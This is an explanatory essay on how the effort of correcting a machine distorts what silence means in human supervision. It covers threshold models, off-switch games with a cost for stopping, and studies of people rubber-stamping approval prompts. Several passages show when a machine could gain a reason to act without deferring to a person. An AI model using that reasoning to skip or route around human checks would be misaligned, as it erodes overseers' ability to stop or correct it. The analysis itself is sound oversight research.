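# Effort costs and thresholds in human decisions to correct a machine

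## Supervising a machine by stepping in only when needed

In supervision by intervention, a machine works on its own and a person corrects it only when that seems necessary. For example, a driver may monitor a lane-keeping system, an engineer may watch a robot arm, or an office worker may let an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks step by step) answer email. Researchers use records of these sessions to improve the machine, and for most of the recorded time the person does nothing. People usually correct a machine only when an error seems worse to them than the effort of correcting it. Their inaction therefore shows only that nothing seemed bad enough to act on, not that they approved. A machine trained to treat inaction as approval can learn to repeat errors that its users merely tolerated.

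The supervisor used to be a trained operator. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that with commercial AI, much of the job falls to ordinary users. Chat providers recommend that users check important answers, and agents ask them for approval along the way, but these users also have other work to do.

For example, an AI office assistant might answer routine email, keep the calendar and file expense claims for one user, who sometimes watches it work and sometimes looks through the results at the end of the day. When the assistant gets something right, the user loses no time. If nobody corrects it, a receipt in the wrong folder loses the user 2 minutes, because they will have to hunt for it later, and an outdated agenda sent to the whole team loses them 10, because it brings back a string of questions. Correcting any error takes 3 minutes, because the user has to open the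 log, undo the step and explain what should have happened. The user can only estimate how much time an uncorrected error will take, and the estimate varies around the true figure with a standard deviation of 1 minute. With these invented numbers, the user almost always corrects the agenda and usually leaves the receipt where it is.

*Stepping in*, or a *correction*, is any act by which a person stops, overrides, redirects or repairs what the machine is doing. *Silence* is the absence of correction while the machine acts, whatever the reason. The 0, 2 or 10 minutes are the *error loss*. The 3 minutes are the *cost of stepping in*, which in other settings includes awkwardness and risk as well as effort. The *threshold* is the error loss above which a person steps in. The misplaced receipt is a *tolerated error*, one that the user notices or could notice but leaves because its error loss is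 below the threshold.

### When nobody answers

Suppose the assistant drafts a reply declining an invitation while the user is on a train with no signal until noon. Under *opt-out supervision*, the machine acts unless someone stops it, so the reply goes out. Under *opt-in approval*, the machine acts only if someone agrees, so the draft is still waiting at noon. The user did nothing in either case, and only the software's setting differed.

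The distinction is older than AI agents. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods's (1999) study of air traffic control, reproduces a ten-step scale of automation that goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step 5, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At step 6, it gives the supervisor a limited time to veto and goes ahead if there is no veto. Pilots call these management by consent and management by exception. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent and said this was mainly because they wanted to stay in control. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short or the workload was high, because approving each action is hardest then. It also moved towards exception when the task was not critical and approval therefore protected least.

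Designers of AI agents face the same choice. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements. The agent can ask before every consequential action, act and then show the result for inspection before going further, or run freely and halt only at a risk signal such as an irreversible operation. In the third arrangement, routine work proceeds unless a person intervenes, and flagged actions wait for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends checkpoints that depend on risk and reversibility, along with monitoring and batch review.

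Users have been moving on their own from approving each action to stepping in when needed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) studied Claude Code, the company's programming agent, when it asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions; by 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) In August 2026, the company changed the default for most individual and team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). An automated check now reviews each action and blocks risky ones, which used to be the user's job, and the agent otherwise keeps working unless the user steps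 in.

Opt-out supervision works only if a correction can still change something. When an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

### How a machine learns from corrections

A *policy* is the rule a machine uses to pick an action in each situation, for example "decline any invitation that clashes with an existing meeting". A *reward function* scores what happens. A *value function* scores a situation or an action by the reward expected to follow from it. Some researchers flip the sign and work with costs instead. The *learned objective* is whichever reward, cost or value function a machine infers from human behaviour and then acts on.

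If the user moves a meeting from 8:30 to 10:00, the software can change its policy directly and book the next such meeting at 10:00. It can also revise its reward function so that early starts count against a plan, which would affect train tickets and phone calls too. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) distinguishes interactive imitation learning, which updates a policy, from methods that learn from corrections in the narrower sense, which update a reward function. An inferred reward applies to more decisions than a copied action does, so a mistake in it affects more of them.

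Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general method for inferring rewards. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options with a higher reward. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so its planned action was probably worse than standing still. By the same logic, someone who does nothing has preferred the robot's plan to switching it off. The designer has to guess what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. They also leave out the effort of pressing the off switch, which hardly matters in an emergency but is important when the error is as small as a misplaced receipt.

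The software makes this inference by updating a probability on evidence. Suppose it starts with even odds that the user dislikes early meetings. Suppose also that people who dislike them move an 8:30 meeting eight times out of ten, and that people who don't mind move one twice out of ten. After one moved meeting, the probability rises from 50% to 80%, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The size of the change depends on those two frequencies. If both groups moved such meetings equally often, the probability would stay at 50%. The software can apply the same calculation to silence, but only if someone supplies figures for how often people stay silent when they are content and when they are not.

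### Three reasons for silence

A user who does not correct a machine's action may approve of it, may not have noticed a problem, or may have noticed one but thought it not worth the effort to correct.

Even professionals often fail to notice problems. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, separates the failure to detect a problem from the failure to intervene in one, and reports that people are relatively poor monitors. In one flight simulator study he cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. What supervisors can catch also depends on which parts of the work they see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a person who approves a plan cannot see a wrong detail in a later step. Supervisors who see every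 step may still miss the one that matters among hundreds.

Requiring a person's approval does not ensure that they review the action. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. If people can approve a prompt without reading it, their not stepping in is even weaker evidence that they reviewed what the machine did.

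Deciding that an error isn't worth correcting is different from failing to notice it, and is the subject here. More attention doesn't change that decision. A perfectly alert user of the office assistant, with a clear display and nothing else to look at, would still leave most 2-minute errors alone because correcting one takes 3 minutes. The user lets small errors through and stops large ones, which distorts the record in one direction. The user's preferences stay the same, since they would still rather have the receipt in the right folder. A learner that knew how much effort stepping in takes could allow for this, whereas a lapse of attention can hide an error of any size.

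Supervisors who miss an error and supervisors who notice it but choose not to correct it both leave no record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had people supervise a robot arm that sorted coloured shapes, and counted every failure that a participant let pass as a missed correction. They also describe these cases as necessary corrections that people withheld, and suggest that participants may have been giving a clumsy robot the benefit of the doubt. Their count doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. There is a similar doubt about Anthropic's result on dangerous commands. The testers worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own at stake, so some of them may have seen the command and not cared. Inattention is surely the larger factor, but we can't tell from the 13.6% how much larger.

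The size of an error also doesn't show whether a user missed it or chose to leave it, because small errors are both harder to see and less worth correcting. A user might say nothing about the misplaced receipt for either reason. The two reasons also reinforce each other. A user who expects nothing worse than 2-minute errors has little reason to look closely, and will then miss things that a glance would have caught. The definition of a tolerated error therefore includes errors that the person could have noticed.

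Sometimes one person has more than one reason for not stepping in. Dekker and Woods describe a 1976 report on steel plants where supervisors worked with newly automated controls. The supervisors often let anomalies escalate, partly because they could see little of what the process was doing, and partly because stepping in might have made things worse, since they were unsure how it would interfere with the automatic compensation for faults.

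### No correction as good behaviour

Many methods for learning from supervision nevertheless assume that no correction means good behaviour. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, explicitly assume that the expert regards some set of situations and actions, the *good-enough region*, as "good enough". The expert leaves the robot in control while it stays inside this region, even if the expert would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as it leaves. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also draw inferences from a person's choice not to intervene, but they add a term for the effort of intervening and criticise earlier methods for not modelling why the expert doesn't intervene. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) applies the scheme to cars, treating states without an intervention as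 good and states from shortly before the driver takes over as bad.

When a supervisor is paying attention, silence can fairly be read as "good enough", but not as "good". Spencer and colleagues nevertheless write of "implicit approval", and Wang and colleagues note that one can treat the lack of an intervention as an endorsement. What counts as good enough depends on the effort of stepping in as well as on the task. If a new button cut the time needed to correct the office assistant from 3 minutes to 1, most 2-minute errors would no longer be good enough to let pass, even though the user's wishes had not changed.

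Designers like the assumption that silence means approval because silence is plentiful and the assumption lets them label every moment without extra work for anyone. In the experiment by Spencer and colleagues, a small robot car learned to take a right turn without collisions from 1,120 samples of driving. The human expert supplied 311, and the other 809 came from stretches in which the expert let the car drive. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt 9% of turns, which leaves about ten silent turns for each interrupted one.

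The periods when a supervisor doesn't intervene can also be useful for training. Spencer and colleagues compared their method, which learns from these periods, with HG-DAgger, an algorithm that keeps only the moments of human control. HG-DAgger needed fewer samples to avoid collisions (560, of which 223 came from the expert), but the car it trained weaved and scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, against 0.0135 for their method. The comparison covered one robot on one corner, with an expert whom the researchers had trained to intervene consistently, but it is decent evidence that discarding the periods without intervention makes the driving less smooth. The researchers also found that an inconsistent expert limits what the car can learn, and they acknowledge that supervision still requires alertness.

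How wrong it can be to read silence as approval depends partly on the person supervising. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked users to train a virtual agent with rewards and punishments, and let them withhold either. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and did not respond to wrong ones, so silence was a sign of error. They did the reverse in only 6. These proportions do not carry over to the office assistant, whose supervisor can correct but not praise. They do show that the meaning of silence depends on the habits of the person giving feedback.

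If a machine treats silence as approval, a missed correction does more harm than an unnecessary one. Wang and colleagues observe that an unnecessary correction still shows the machine a proper way to do the task. An uncorrected failure, however, can teach the machine that the failure was correct. The office assistant would count the misplaced receipt as a success, and the evidence for this would seem stronger each time the user let the error pass. Discarding silence wastes most of the record, but counting it as approval turns tolerated errors into good examples, so it remains unclear what a learner should conclude from an hour in which nobody stepped in.

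## The rule that people step in when an error costs more than correcting it

To conclude anything from such an hour, a learner needs to know how often people correct errors of a given size. Under the simplest rule, a person steps in if the error loss D is greater than the cost of stepping in c, measured in the same units, and otherwise does nothing. With c = 3, the office user corrects the outdated agenda (D = 10) and leaves the misplaced receipt (D = 2).

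Leaving the receipt is reasonable, because correcting every such error would take a user more time over a week than letting them go.

### Adding noise

The sharp rule predicts that the user never corrects an error of 2 minutes 59 seconds and always corrects one of 3 minutes 1 second. Nobody behaves like that, if only because nobody can tell the two apart. Suppose instead that the user's estimate of the error loss is D plus a random error, and that the random error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The user steps in if the estimate comes out above c. That happens when the random error is larger than c − D, and its probability is

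Φ((D − c) / s),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

In the office example, s is 1 minute. The user corrects a 2-minute error only after overestimating it by more than 1 minute, or one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. The user "corrects" something that was already right only after overestimating the error by more than 3 minutes, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The user would leave the 10-minute agenda error uncorrected only after underestimating it by 7 minutes, which practically never happens. The last column of the table shows the same errors with the button that cuts the time needed for a correction to 1 minute.

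| Error loss | Sharp rule, c = 3 | Noisy rule, c = 3 | Noisy rule, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | never corrected | 0.1% | 16% |
| 2 minutes | never corrected | 16% | 84% |
| 10 minutes | always corrected | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

These rates are calculated from invented figures, so they illustrate the rule but are not evidence for it. With the button, the user also undoes 16% of the correct work. That figure is probably too high, because the formula applies the same noise to all receipts, even though a correctly filed receipt is easier to judge than a misfiled one.

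The cost c sets where the curve crosses 50%, and the noise s sets how steep it is there. If s were 3 minutes, the user would correct 37% of the 2-minute errors and 16% of the correct actions, and corrections would be much weaker evidence of what had gone wrong. Noise can come from variation in c as well as from misjudging the error, since 3 minutes is easier to spare on some afternoons than on others. If c also varied with a standard deviation of 1 minute, independently of the estimate, the combined noise would be √2, or about 1.4 minutes, and the correction rate for misplaced receipts would rise from 16% to 24%. Someone who saw only the corrections could not tell the two sources of noise apart.

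Noisy corrections also waste time. Each misplaced receipt the user corrects takes 3 minutes instead of 2, so the average receipt takes 2.16 minutes, slightly more than if the user had never corrected any.

The formula is too simple because it treats every action separately. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL*, using data from eight participants, that people step in when a robot's progress stalls rather than in response to a single bad action.

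### What the person expects to gain

So far the user has judged an error after it happened, but someone watching a machine at work often has to decide beforehand, based only on what they expect it to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık, whose learning method uses the noisy rule, give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. D then becomes an expected loss, the chance of the error multiplied by its size. Suppose the office user sees the assistant attach a file to a message for the whole team, and stepping in still takes 3 minutes. Interrupting is worthwhile only if the chance that the file is the outdated agenda is above 30%, because 0.3 × 10 minutes = 3 minutes.

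Under this rule, a person with wrong or missing information can fail to step in even when the error is very large. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives a warehouse example. A robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the stack will probably fall, but the floor operator can't see this. The retrieval is worth −840 to the operator if the bracket is bad and +430 if it is sound, and the operator puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30%. The expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so the operator lets the robot proceed, even though stopping it costs nothing in this example. The operator would stop it only if the chance of a bad bracket were above about 34%. If stopping cost 100, the chance would have to be above about 42%, by the same formula.

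A correction may also fail. If it works with probability p and otherwise leaves the error as it was, its expected benefit is pD, and the threshold rises from c to c/p. A user who thinks that only three out of four corrections work gains nothing on average by correcting errors that would lose less than 4 minutes. If only half work, the threshold is 6 minutes. The threshold rises further if a failed correction can do damage, as the steel-plant supervisors in Dekker and Woods's account feared. With p at 0.75 and a further 4 minutes lost whenever the correction fails, stepping in is worthwhile only for errors that would lose more than 5.3 minutes.

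*Queue & AI* (2026) has a threshold of this kind for people who review AI-written drafts, who check a draft only if the perceived risk of an error is high enough. The threshold rises with the value of the reviewer's time and falls with the loss from an undetected error and with the effectiveness of review. The agenda behaves the same way, with the user needing a 30% chance of error before stepping in at p = 1 and a 40% chance at p = 0.75. In *Queue & AI*, a longer queue also makes each minute of the reviewer's time more valuable, so more drafts go out unchecked when there are more to review.

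### One-off and lasting corrections

Part of the user's 3 minutes goes on explaining what should have happened. If the software discards the explanation at the end of the session, the correction saves one receipt, worth 2 minutes, and is not worth making. If the software keeps it and files later receipts properly, the correction also saves the later losses. With n more misplaced receipts to come, the benefit is (1 + n) × 2 minutes. One more is enough, since 4 is greater than 3. With the noise still at 1 minute, the user's correction rate jumps from 16% to 84%, although the error, the effort and the user are all the same as before. (The noise would really be larger, because the user now has to guess how often the error will come back.)

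A lasting fix may take longer than a single correction. If writing a standing instruction for the assistant took the user 12 minutes, it would save time overall from the seventh receipt on.

This calculation depends on whether the user believes the correction will last. Suppose four more misplaced receipts are on their way, and the user thinks an explanation has a 10% chance of sticking. The expected benefit is 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8 minutes, so under the sharp rule, the user leaves the receipt alone. A user who was sure the explanation would stick would expect to save 10 minutes and would correct the receipt at once. People who have watched a machine repeat errors they had already corrected therefore have good reason to stop correcting it, and in the record alone they may look like people whose machine has improved.

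When many people share a machine, each of them counts only their own part of the saving. If 1,000 people use the assistant, one correction might fix the filing fault for everybody and prevent another 200 misplaced receipts. That would save the group 400 minutes, but the user who makes the correction can expect only 0.2 of those receipts, or 0.4 minutes. Adding today's receipt brings that user's saving to 2.4 minutes, which is less than the 3 minutes the correction takes. Under the sharp rule, every user in turn leaves the error alone, and the group loses those 400 minutes.

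Noise helps here. At a benefit of 2.4 minutes, the correction rate is 27%, so the fault lasts for about four receipts on average before somebody corrects it. But this works only if one correction is enough to fix the fault. If the vendor waits for 50 similar reports, a single report hardly changes anything and the correction rate falls back to about 16%. Collecting 50 reports would then take around 315 misplaced receipts, more than the 200 expected.

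### The off-switch game with a cost for stopping

The threshold also affects how much a machine can rely on people to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that can take an action immediately without consulting a person, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the person allow or stop it. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The machine's goal is to benefit the person, but only the person knows U.

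In the original game, stopping the machine takes no effort, so a rational person stops it exactly when U is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the possible values of U. Suppose U is −1 with probability 0.8 and +1 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth −0.6 on average and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.2, because the person stops the bad action and allows the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, deferring is never worse than either alternative and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. A machine that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

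If stopping the machine costs c, the person gets U by letting it go ahead and −c by stopping it, so they stop it only if U is below −c. This is the sharp rule again, with D equal to −U. Deferring is worth E[max(U, −c)].

Deferring is still never worse than acting. For every value of U, max(U, −c) is at least U, so its average is at least the average of U. The difference between these averages is the average amount by which the error loss exceeds c, counted as zero when the loss is c or less. If no possible error loss exceeds c, the person never steps in, and deferring and acting give the same result.

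But deferring can be worse than switching off. With c = 2 and the same odds as before, the person won't spend 2 in effort to avoid a loss of 1, so they let both actions through. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, against 0 for not acting at all. Deferring can also be worse at lower values of c. For any c below 1, the person stops the bad action, and deferring is worth 0.2 − 0.8c, which is negative once c is above 0.25. At c = 0.5, the person stops every bad action but would still be better off if the machine had switched off, because deferring is worth −0.2.

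In general, deferring beats switching off only if the average gain from good actions exceeds the average loss from bad ones, with each loss capped at c. Under the sharp rule, a single deferred decision can never leave the person worse off than −c.

The office assistant can run into this problem with a blurred receipt. If it leaves the receipt in the inbox, the user files it by hand in 1 minute. A correct guess saves that minute, while a wrong guess leads to a 2-minute search later, 1 minute longer than filing by hand. Suppose the assistant guesses right one time in five, as in the odds above. A user who would lose 3 minutes by stopping the assistant will let every guess stand. The assistant therefore does best to leave the receipt in the inbox, because it can't rely on the user to object to a guess.

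At least with the sharp rule, a cost of stopping gives the machine no reason to bypass the person, so the part of the original result that matters most for safety still holds. But the machine can no longer always propose a doubtful action and count on the person to correct it if necessary.

Noise in the person's judgement weakens even the first part. Take c = 2 again, with a noise of 1. The person now sometimes spends 2 in effort to avoid a loss of 1, and the value of deferring falls from −0.6 to about −0.73, below that of acting. Switching off is still the best choice here. But if the odds are reversed, with an 80% chance that the action is good, acting is worth 0.60 and deferring about 0.57. A machine that counted the person's wasted effort as a loss would have a small reason to act without offering the choice.

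### Off-switch models with costly or imperfect people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a noisy person, who lets an action of value U go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Apart from the exact shape of the curve, this is the noisy threshold rule with c set to 0. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that if the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, the machine should defer when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If σ is 2 and β is still 1, the range widens to between −2 and 2. Above the range the machine should act, and below it the machine should switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a case for acting is a self-driving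 car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is quite sure of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

The condition is the same for good and bad prospects because this person allows an action worth +1 as often as they stop one worth −1. A cost of stopping removes that balance, and the person with c = 2 allows both actions every time. An observer who assumed that person was merely noisy would expect as many good actions stopped as bad ones allowed, but would find bad actions allowed and no good ones stopped.

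The two kinds of mistake need not balance in the model in Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues' (2017) *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. The model multiplies the chance that the action is good, the chance that the person then allows it, and the average value of a good action, then adds the same product for bad actions. If the person allows everything, the running odds give 0.2 × 1 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 × (−1) = −0.6, which is correct. The formula fits less well in two other cases. At c = 0.5 the person makes no mistakes about which actions to stop, so the formula gives 0.2, but the true value is −0.2 because the formula omits the cost of stopping. The formula also uses one average for all bad actions. If these lose 1 or 10 equally often and the person tolerates only the small losses, the formula gives 0.5 × (−5.5) = −2.75 per bad action, when the correct value is −0.5. This is a serious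 gap here because the threshold rule is about tolerance that depends on the size of the error.

Other models include a cost but attach it to a different event. In Freedman and Gleave's (2022) *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, every question has a cost for the person, even when they approve the action, because listening and thinking take time. Their example is a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. They conclude that the best robot will sometimes act on an uncertain plan without asking. Suppose the action is good (+1) with probability 0.8 and bad (−1) with probability 0.2, so acting is worth 0.6. If every question costs 0.5, as in opt-in approval, asking is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the robot should just act. If only stopping costs 0.5, as in opt-out supervision, deferring is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the robot should defer.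 Much of the disagreement over whether costs undermine deference seems to come from which of these two cases a model assumes.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a machine that either goes ahead or asks at each step, while a person chooses to trust or to oversee. There is one cost for being asked and another for overseeing. In a grid world with patches of lava, two simulated players learned to avoid every violation, with intervention rates settling at about 28%. But each cost was 0.1 and each violation carried a penalty of 50, so every error was far above the threshold for stepping in. Overman and Bayati recommend a large penalty to ensure this. That makes sense for lava, but it leaves out errors like the misplaced receipt, which people dislike but which are too small to be worth stopping.

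Even a rational person who can give feedback at no cost can be a poor safeguard if the person and the machine have different information. In the file-deletion game from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the person knows which of two operating systems is running, and the machine can detect whether the code suits the old one or the new one. Matching code is worth +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. Old code on the new system causes a minor failure (−1), and new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5). If the machine always defers, the person does best by allowing the code on the new system and refusing it on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. If the machine runs old code without asking and defers only on new code, the average rises to 1.75.

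Tong's warehouse game combines missing information with a cost. The robot can ask the operator for a decision, at a cost of 100, and as in Overman and Bayati's game, the operator cannot stop a robot that does not ask. If the operator treats requests as routine and would let the retrieval go ahead anyway, the robot has no reason to ask, and the stack falls. But when both understand that the robot asks only if it has found a hazard, the operator stops it at once. That arrangement is worth 96 more on average than never asking, even with a 50% chance that this particular operator would not mind the outcome.

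Tong also considers an operator who reacts only from the next round on. The first request then has no effect in its own round and helps only later, like the user's explanation about the receipts. This delay barely changes when the robot should ask. With an operator who reacts at once, the robot should ask if the chance that the operator minds is above 12%. With the delay, and with each round counting for 90% as much as the one before, the threshold rises to 13%.

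## The effort, social cost and risk of stepping in

The office user's 3 minutes are all effort, but c can also include awkwardness, risk and blame. A better button reduces the effort but not the blame, so it matters which part of c is large.

### Pushing a robot arm

Effort is easiest to study when it is physical force. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a 2017 conference paper, modelled a person who pushes a robot arm while it works, for example pressing it down because it is carrying a mug too high above the table. The reward at each moment is

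θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of features of the movement, such as the height of the mug, and θ is a list of weights for how much the person cares about each. The reward for the task is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The force of the push is u, and λ is a positive constant that sets how much effort counts against the reward. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a longer treatment of the same model, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) explain that they list effort separately to stress that the robot should not rely on human guidance.

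Because the model squares the force, doubling a push quadruples the penalty, while a very light push adds almost no penalty. Suppose a push of strength u improves the task by b × u. The net benefit is bu − λu², which is highest at u = b/(2λ), and that is above zero for any error the person dislikes at all. The squared penalty alone therefore predicts a gentle push even for a small error. Leaving such an error alone makes sense only if there is also a fixed penalty k, such as the effort of getting up from a chair, that applies however lightly the person pushes. The net benefit of the best push is then b²/(4λ) − k. With λ = 1 and k = 1.5, the person leaves an error with b = 2, where the net benefit would be −0.5, and corrects an error with b = 4, where it would be 2.5.

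In their simulations, Losey and colleagues set a threshold by hand, so that the simulated person guides the robot back only when it strays more than a fixed distance from the path the person wants. The researchers acknowledge that this person does not behave as their model predicts, but report very similar results with a simulated person who does.

The effort penalty also plays no part in what the robot learns. After a push, the software compares the path the person seems to want with the path it had planned, and raises the weight of any feature that is higher on the wanted path. The penalty drops out because it is the same whatever the weights are. If nobody pushes, the two paths are identical and the weights don't change. The robot therefore doesn't treat the lack of a push as approval, but it also can't distinguish a person who is satisfied from one who didn't want to make the effort.

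How much force people need depends heavily on what the robot does after they let go. In an experiment that both papers report, ten people with technical backgrounds corrected an arm that was carrying a cup at a tilt, too high, or over a laptop. One version of the arm learned from each push. The other gave way and then returned to its original path, so people had to keep pushing. The learning arm needed significantly less force and less contact time in all three tasks. It scored 5.1 and the other arm 1.25 on a seven-point scale where higher scores meant less effort. The experiment is good evidence that a robot's design affects how much effort it takes to correct. But the researchers had told participants to correct the arm, with as little contact as possible, so the results don't show how many errors people would leave uncorrected because of the effort.

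A correction can also create more work if the robot learns the wrong thing from it. Someone who presses a mug down may accidentally tilt it, and the robot may infer that they like it tilted. Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the robot's arm towards their own body while trying to lower it. When the robot learned from everything that a push changed, this person had to make corrections in an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 when it learned only from the largest change, because they also had to undo what the robot had learned by accident.

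### Watching and switching

Supervisors at a screen spend time and attention instead of force. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define *supervisor burden* as

B = L × C + D

where C is the expected number of switches between robot and human control, in either direction, L is the time that one switch takes, and D is the number of actions the person takes while in control, each lasting one unit of time. Switching takes time because the person has to stop what they are doing, take the controls and work out what is going on. A supervisor who takes control ten times for two actions each has a burden of 20L + 20. One who takes control twice for ten actions each does the same amount of work but has a burden of only 4L + 20. If a switch takes 5 units, that is 120 against 40.

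*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) expresses the burden on the human as C × (L + I), where C is the number of interventions, L accounts for switching to human control and back, and I is the average number of actions per intervention.

Correcting errors in batches can be worthwhile even when correcting one is not, because the user switches tasks only once. Suppose that 2 of the office user's 3 minutes go on leaving other work and opening the log, and 1 on undoing the step and explaining. Correcting one misplaced receipt still takes longer than it saves, but correcting three together takes 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 minutes and saves 6. A user who reviews the results at the end of the day may therefore correct errors they would leave alone while watching live.

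The LazyDAgger algorithm reduces the supervisor's burden by making interventions fewer and longer. The robot hands over control when it predicts that its action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set limit, and takes control back only when the difference falls below a stricter limit. SafeDAgger, an earlier algorithm, uses a single limit, so control can pass back and forth rapidly. LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches of control than SafeDAgger across three simulated movement tasks. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, it needed fewer switches but more supervisor actions, so it saves time there only if the avoided switches would have taken longer than the extra actions.

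The ThriftyDAgger study measured some of these costs in people. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots that each had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. With three of the methods, the robots signaled for help, and the participant played a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all the robots continuously, decided for themselves when to step in, and did not play the game. The table gives the averages for sessions of 350 time steps.

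| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions | Actions by the person | Card pairs found | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | person | 10.6 | 198 | no game | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | robot | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | robot | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

The burden formula gives HG-DAgger a lower burden than LazyDAgger unless a switch there and back takes more than about 36 time steps. This can't be right, because the formula counts watching as no burden. Participants using HG-DAgger acted in 198 of the 350 steps and spent most of the rest watching, and they reported more mental load and frustration than with LazyDAgger. The study did not measure the burden of watching, because participants were told not to play the card game while watching, so nobody knows how many pairs they might have found.

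Unlike the other costs of stepping in, the time spent watching for an error should not affect whether correcting it is worthwhile, because that time is already gone when the person notices the error. It does affect whether they look at all. Suppose the office user needs 5 minutes to check the day's outgoing messages. Correcting an outdated agenda takes 3 minutes and saves 10, a gain of 7. If that is the only error worth catching, checking is worthwhile only on days when the chance of it is above 5/7, or about 71%, so a user who hardly ever checks may be making a sensible choice.

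### Politeness and office rules

People may also hold back because correcting someone is awkward. It is uncertain how far this applies to machines, and the following study offers only an analogy. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025), 42 people directed a "trainee robot" that put clothes into baskets. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that the robot was a professional actor in mirrored sunglasses. With 26 of the participants, the actor deliberately got six of the twelve items wrong.

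Participants said "please" 420 times over items with an error and 244 times over items without one. They said "sorry" 31 and 15 times, respectively. Some seemed to think their own instructions had caused the mistake. The counts probably exaggerate the effect of errors on politeness, because correcting an error usually took another request, which gave participants another chance to say "please". The task required participants to have errors corrected, so the study cannot show whether embarrassment would have stopped anyone from asking for a correction.

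Participants' reactions also weakened as the errors went on. One participant laughed, smiled and leaned towards the actor at the first error, but only smiled and said "ok" at the fourth. Barnard and colleagues suggest that participants came to accept the errors or resigned themselves to them. Resignation would lower the expected benefit of a correction, and so the correction rate. Correcting the actor may instead have become less awkward, which would lower c and raise the correction rate.

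An employer's rules can make stepping in harder. If the office user's employer required a written reason each time someone undid the assistant's work, and writing it took 2 minutes, the effort of stepping in would rise from 3 minutes to 5. With the usual noise of 1 minute, the user would correct a 4-minute error only 16% of the time, instead of 84%. Requiring a manager's consent would add a wait, and perhaps some embarrassment. Such rules may be sensible where people often undo good work, but corrections would fall as soon as the rules took effect, even if the assistant's work hadn't improved.

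### When taking over makes things worse

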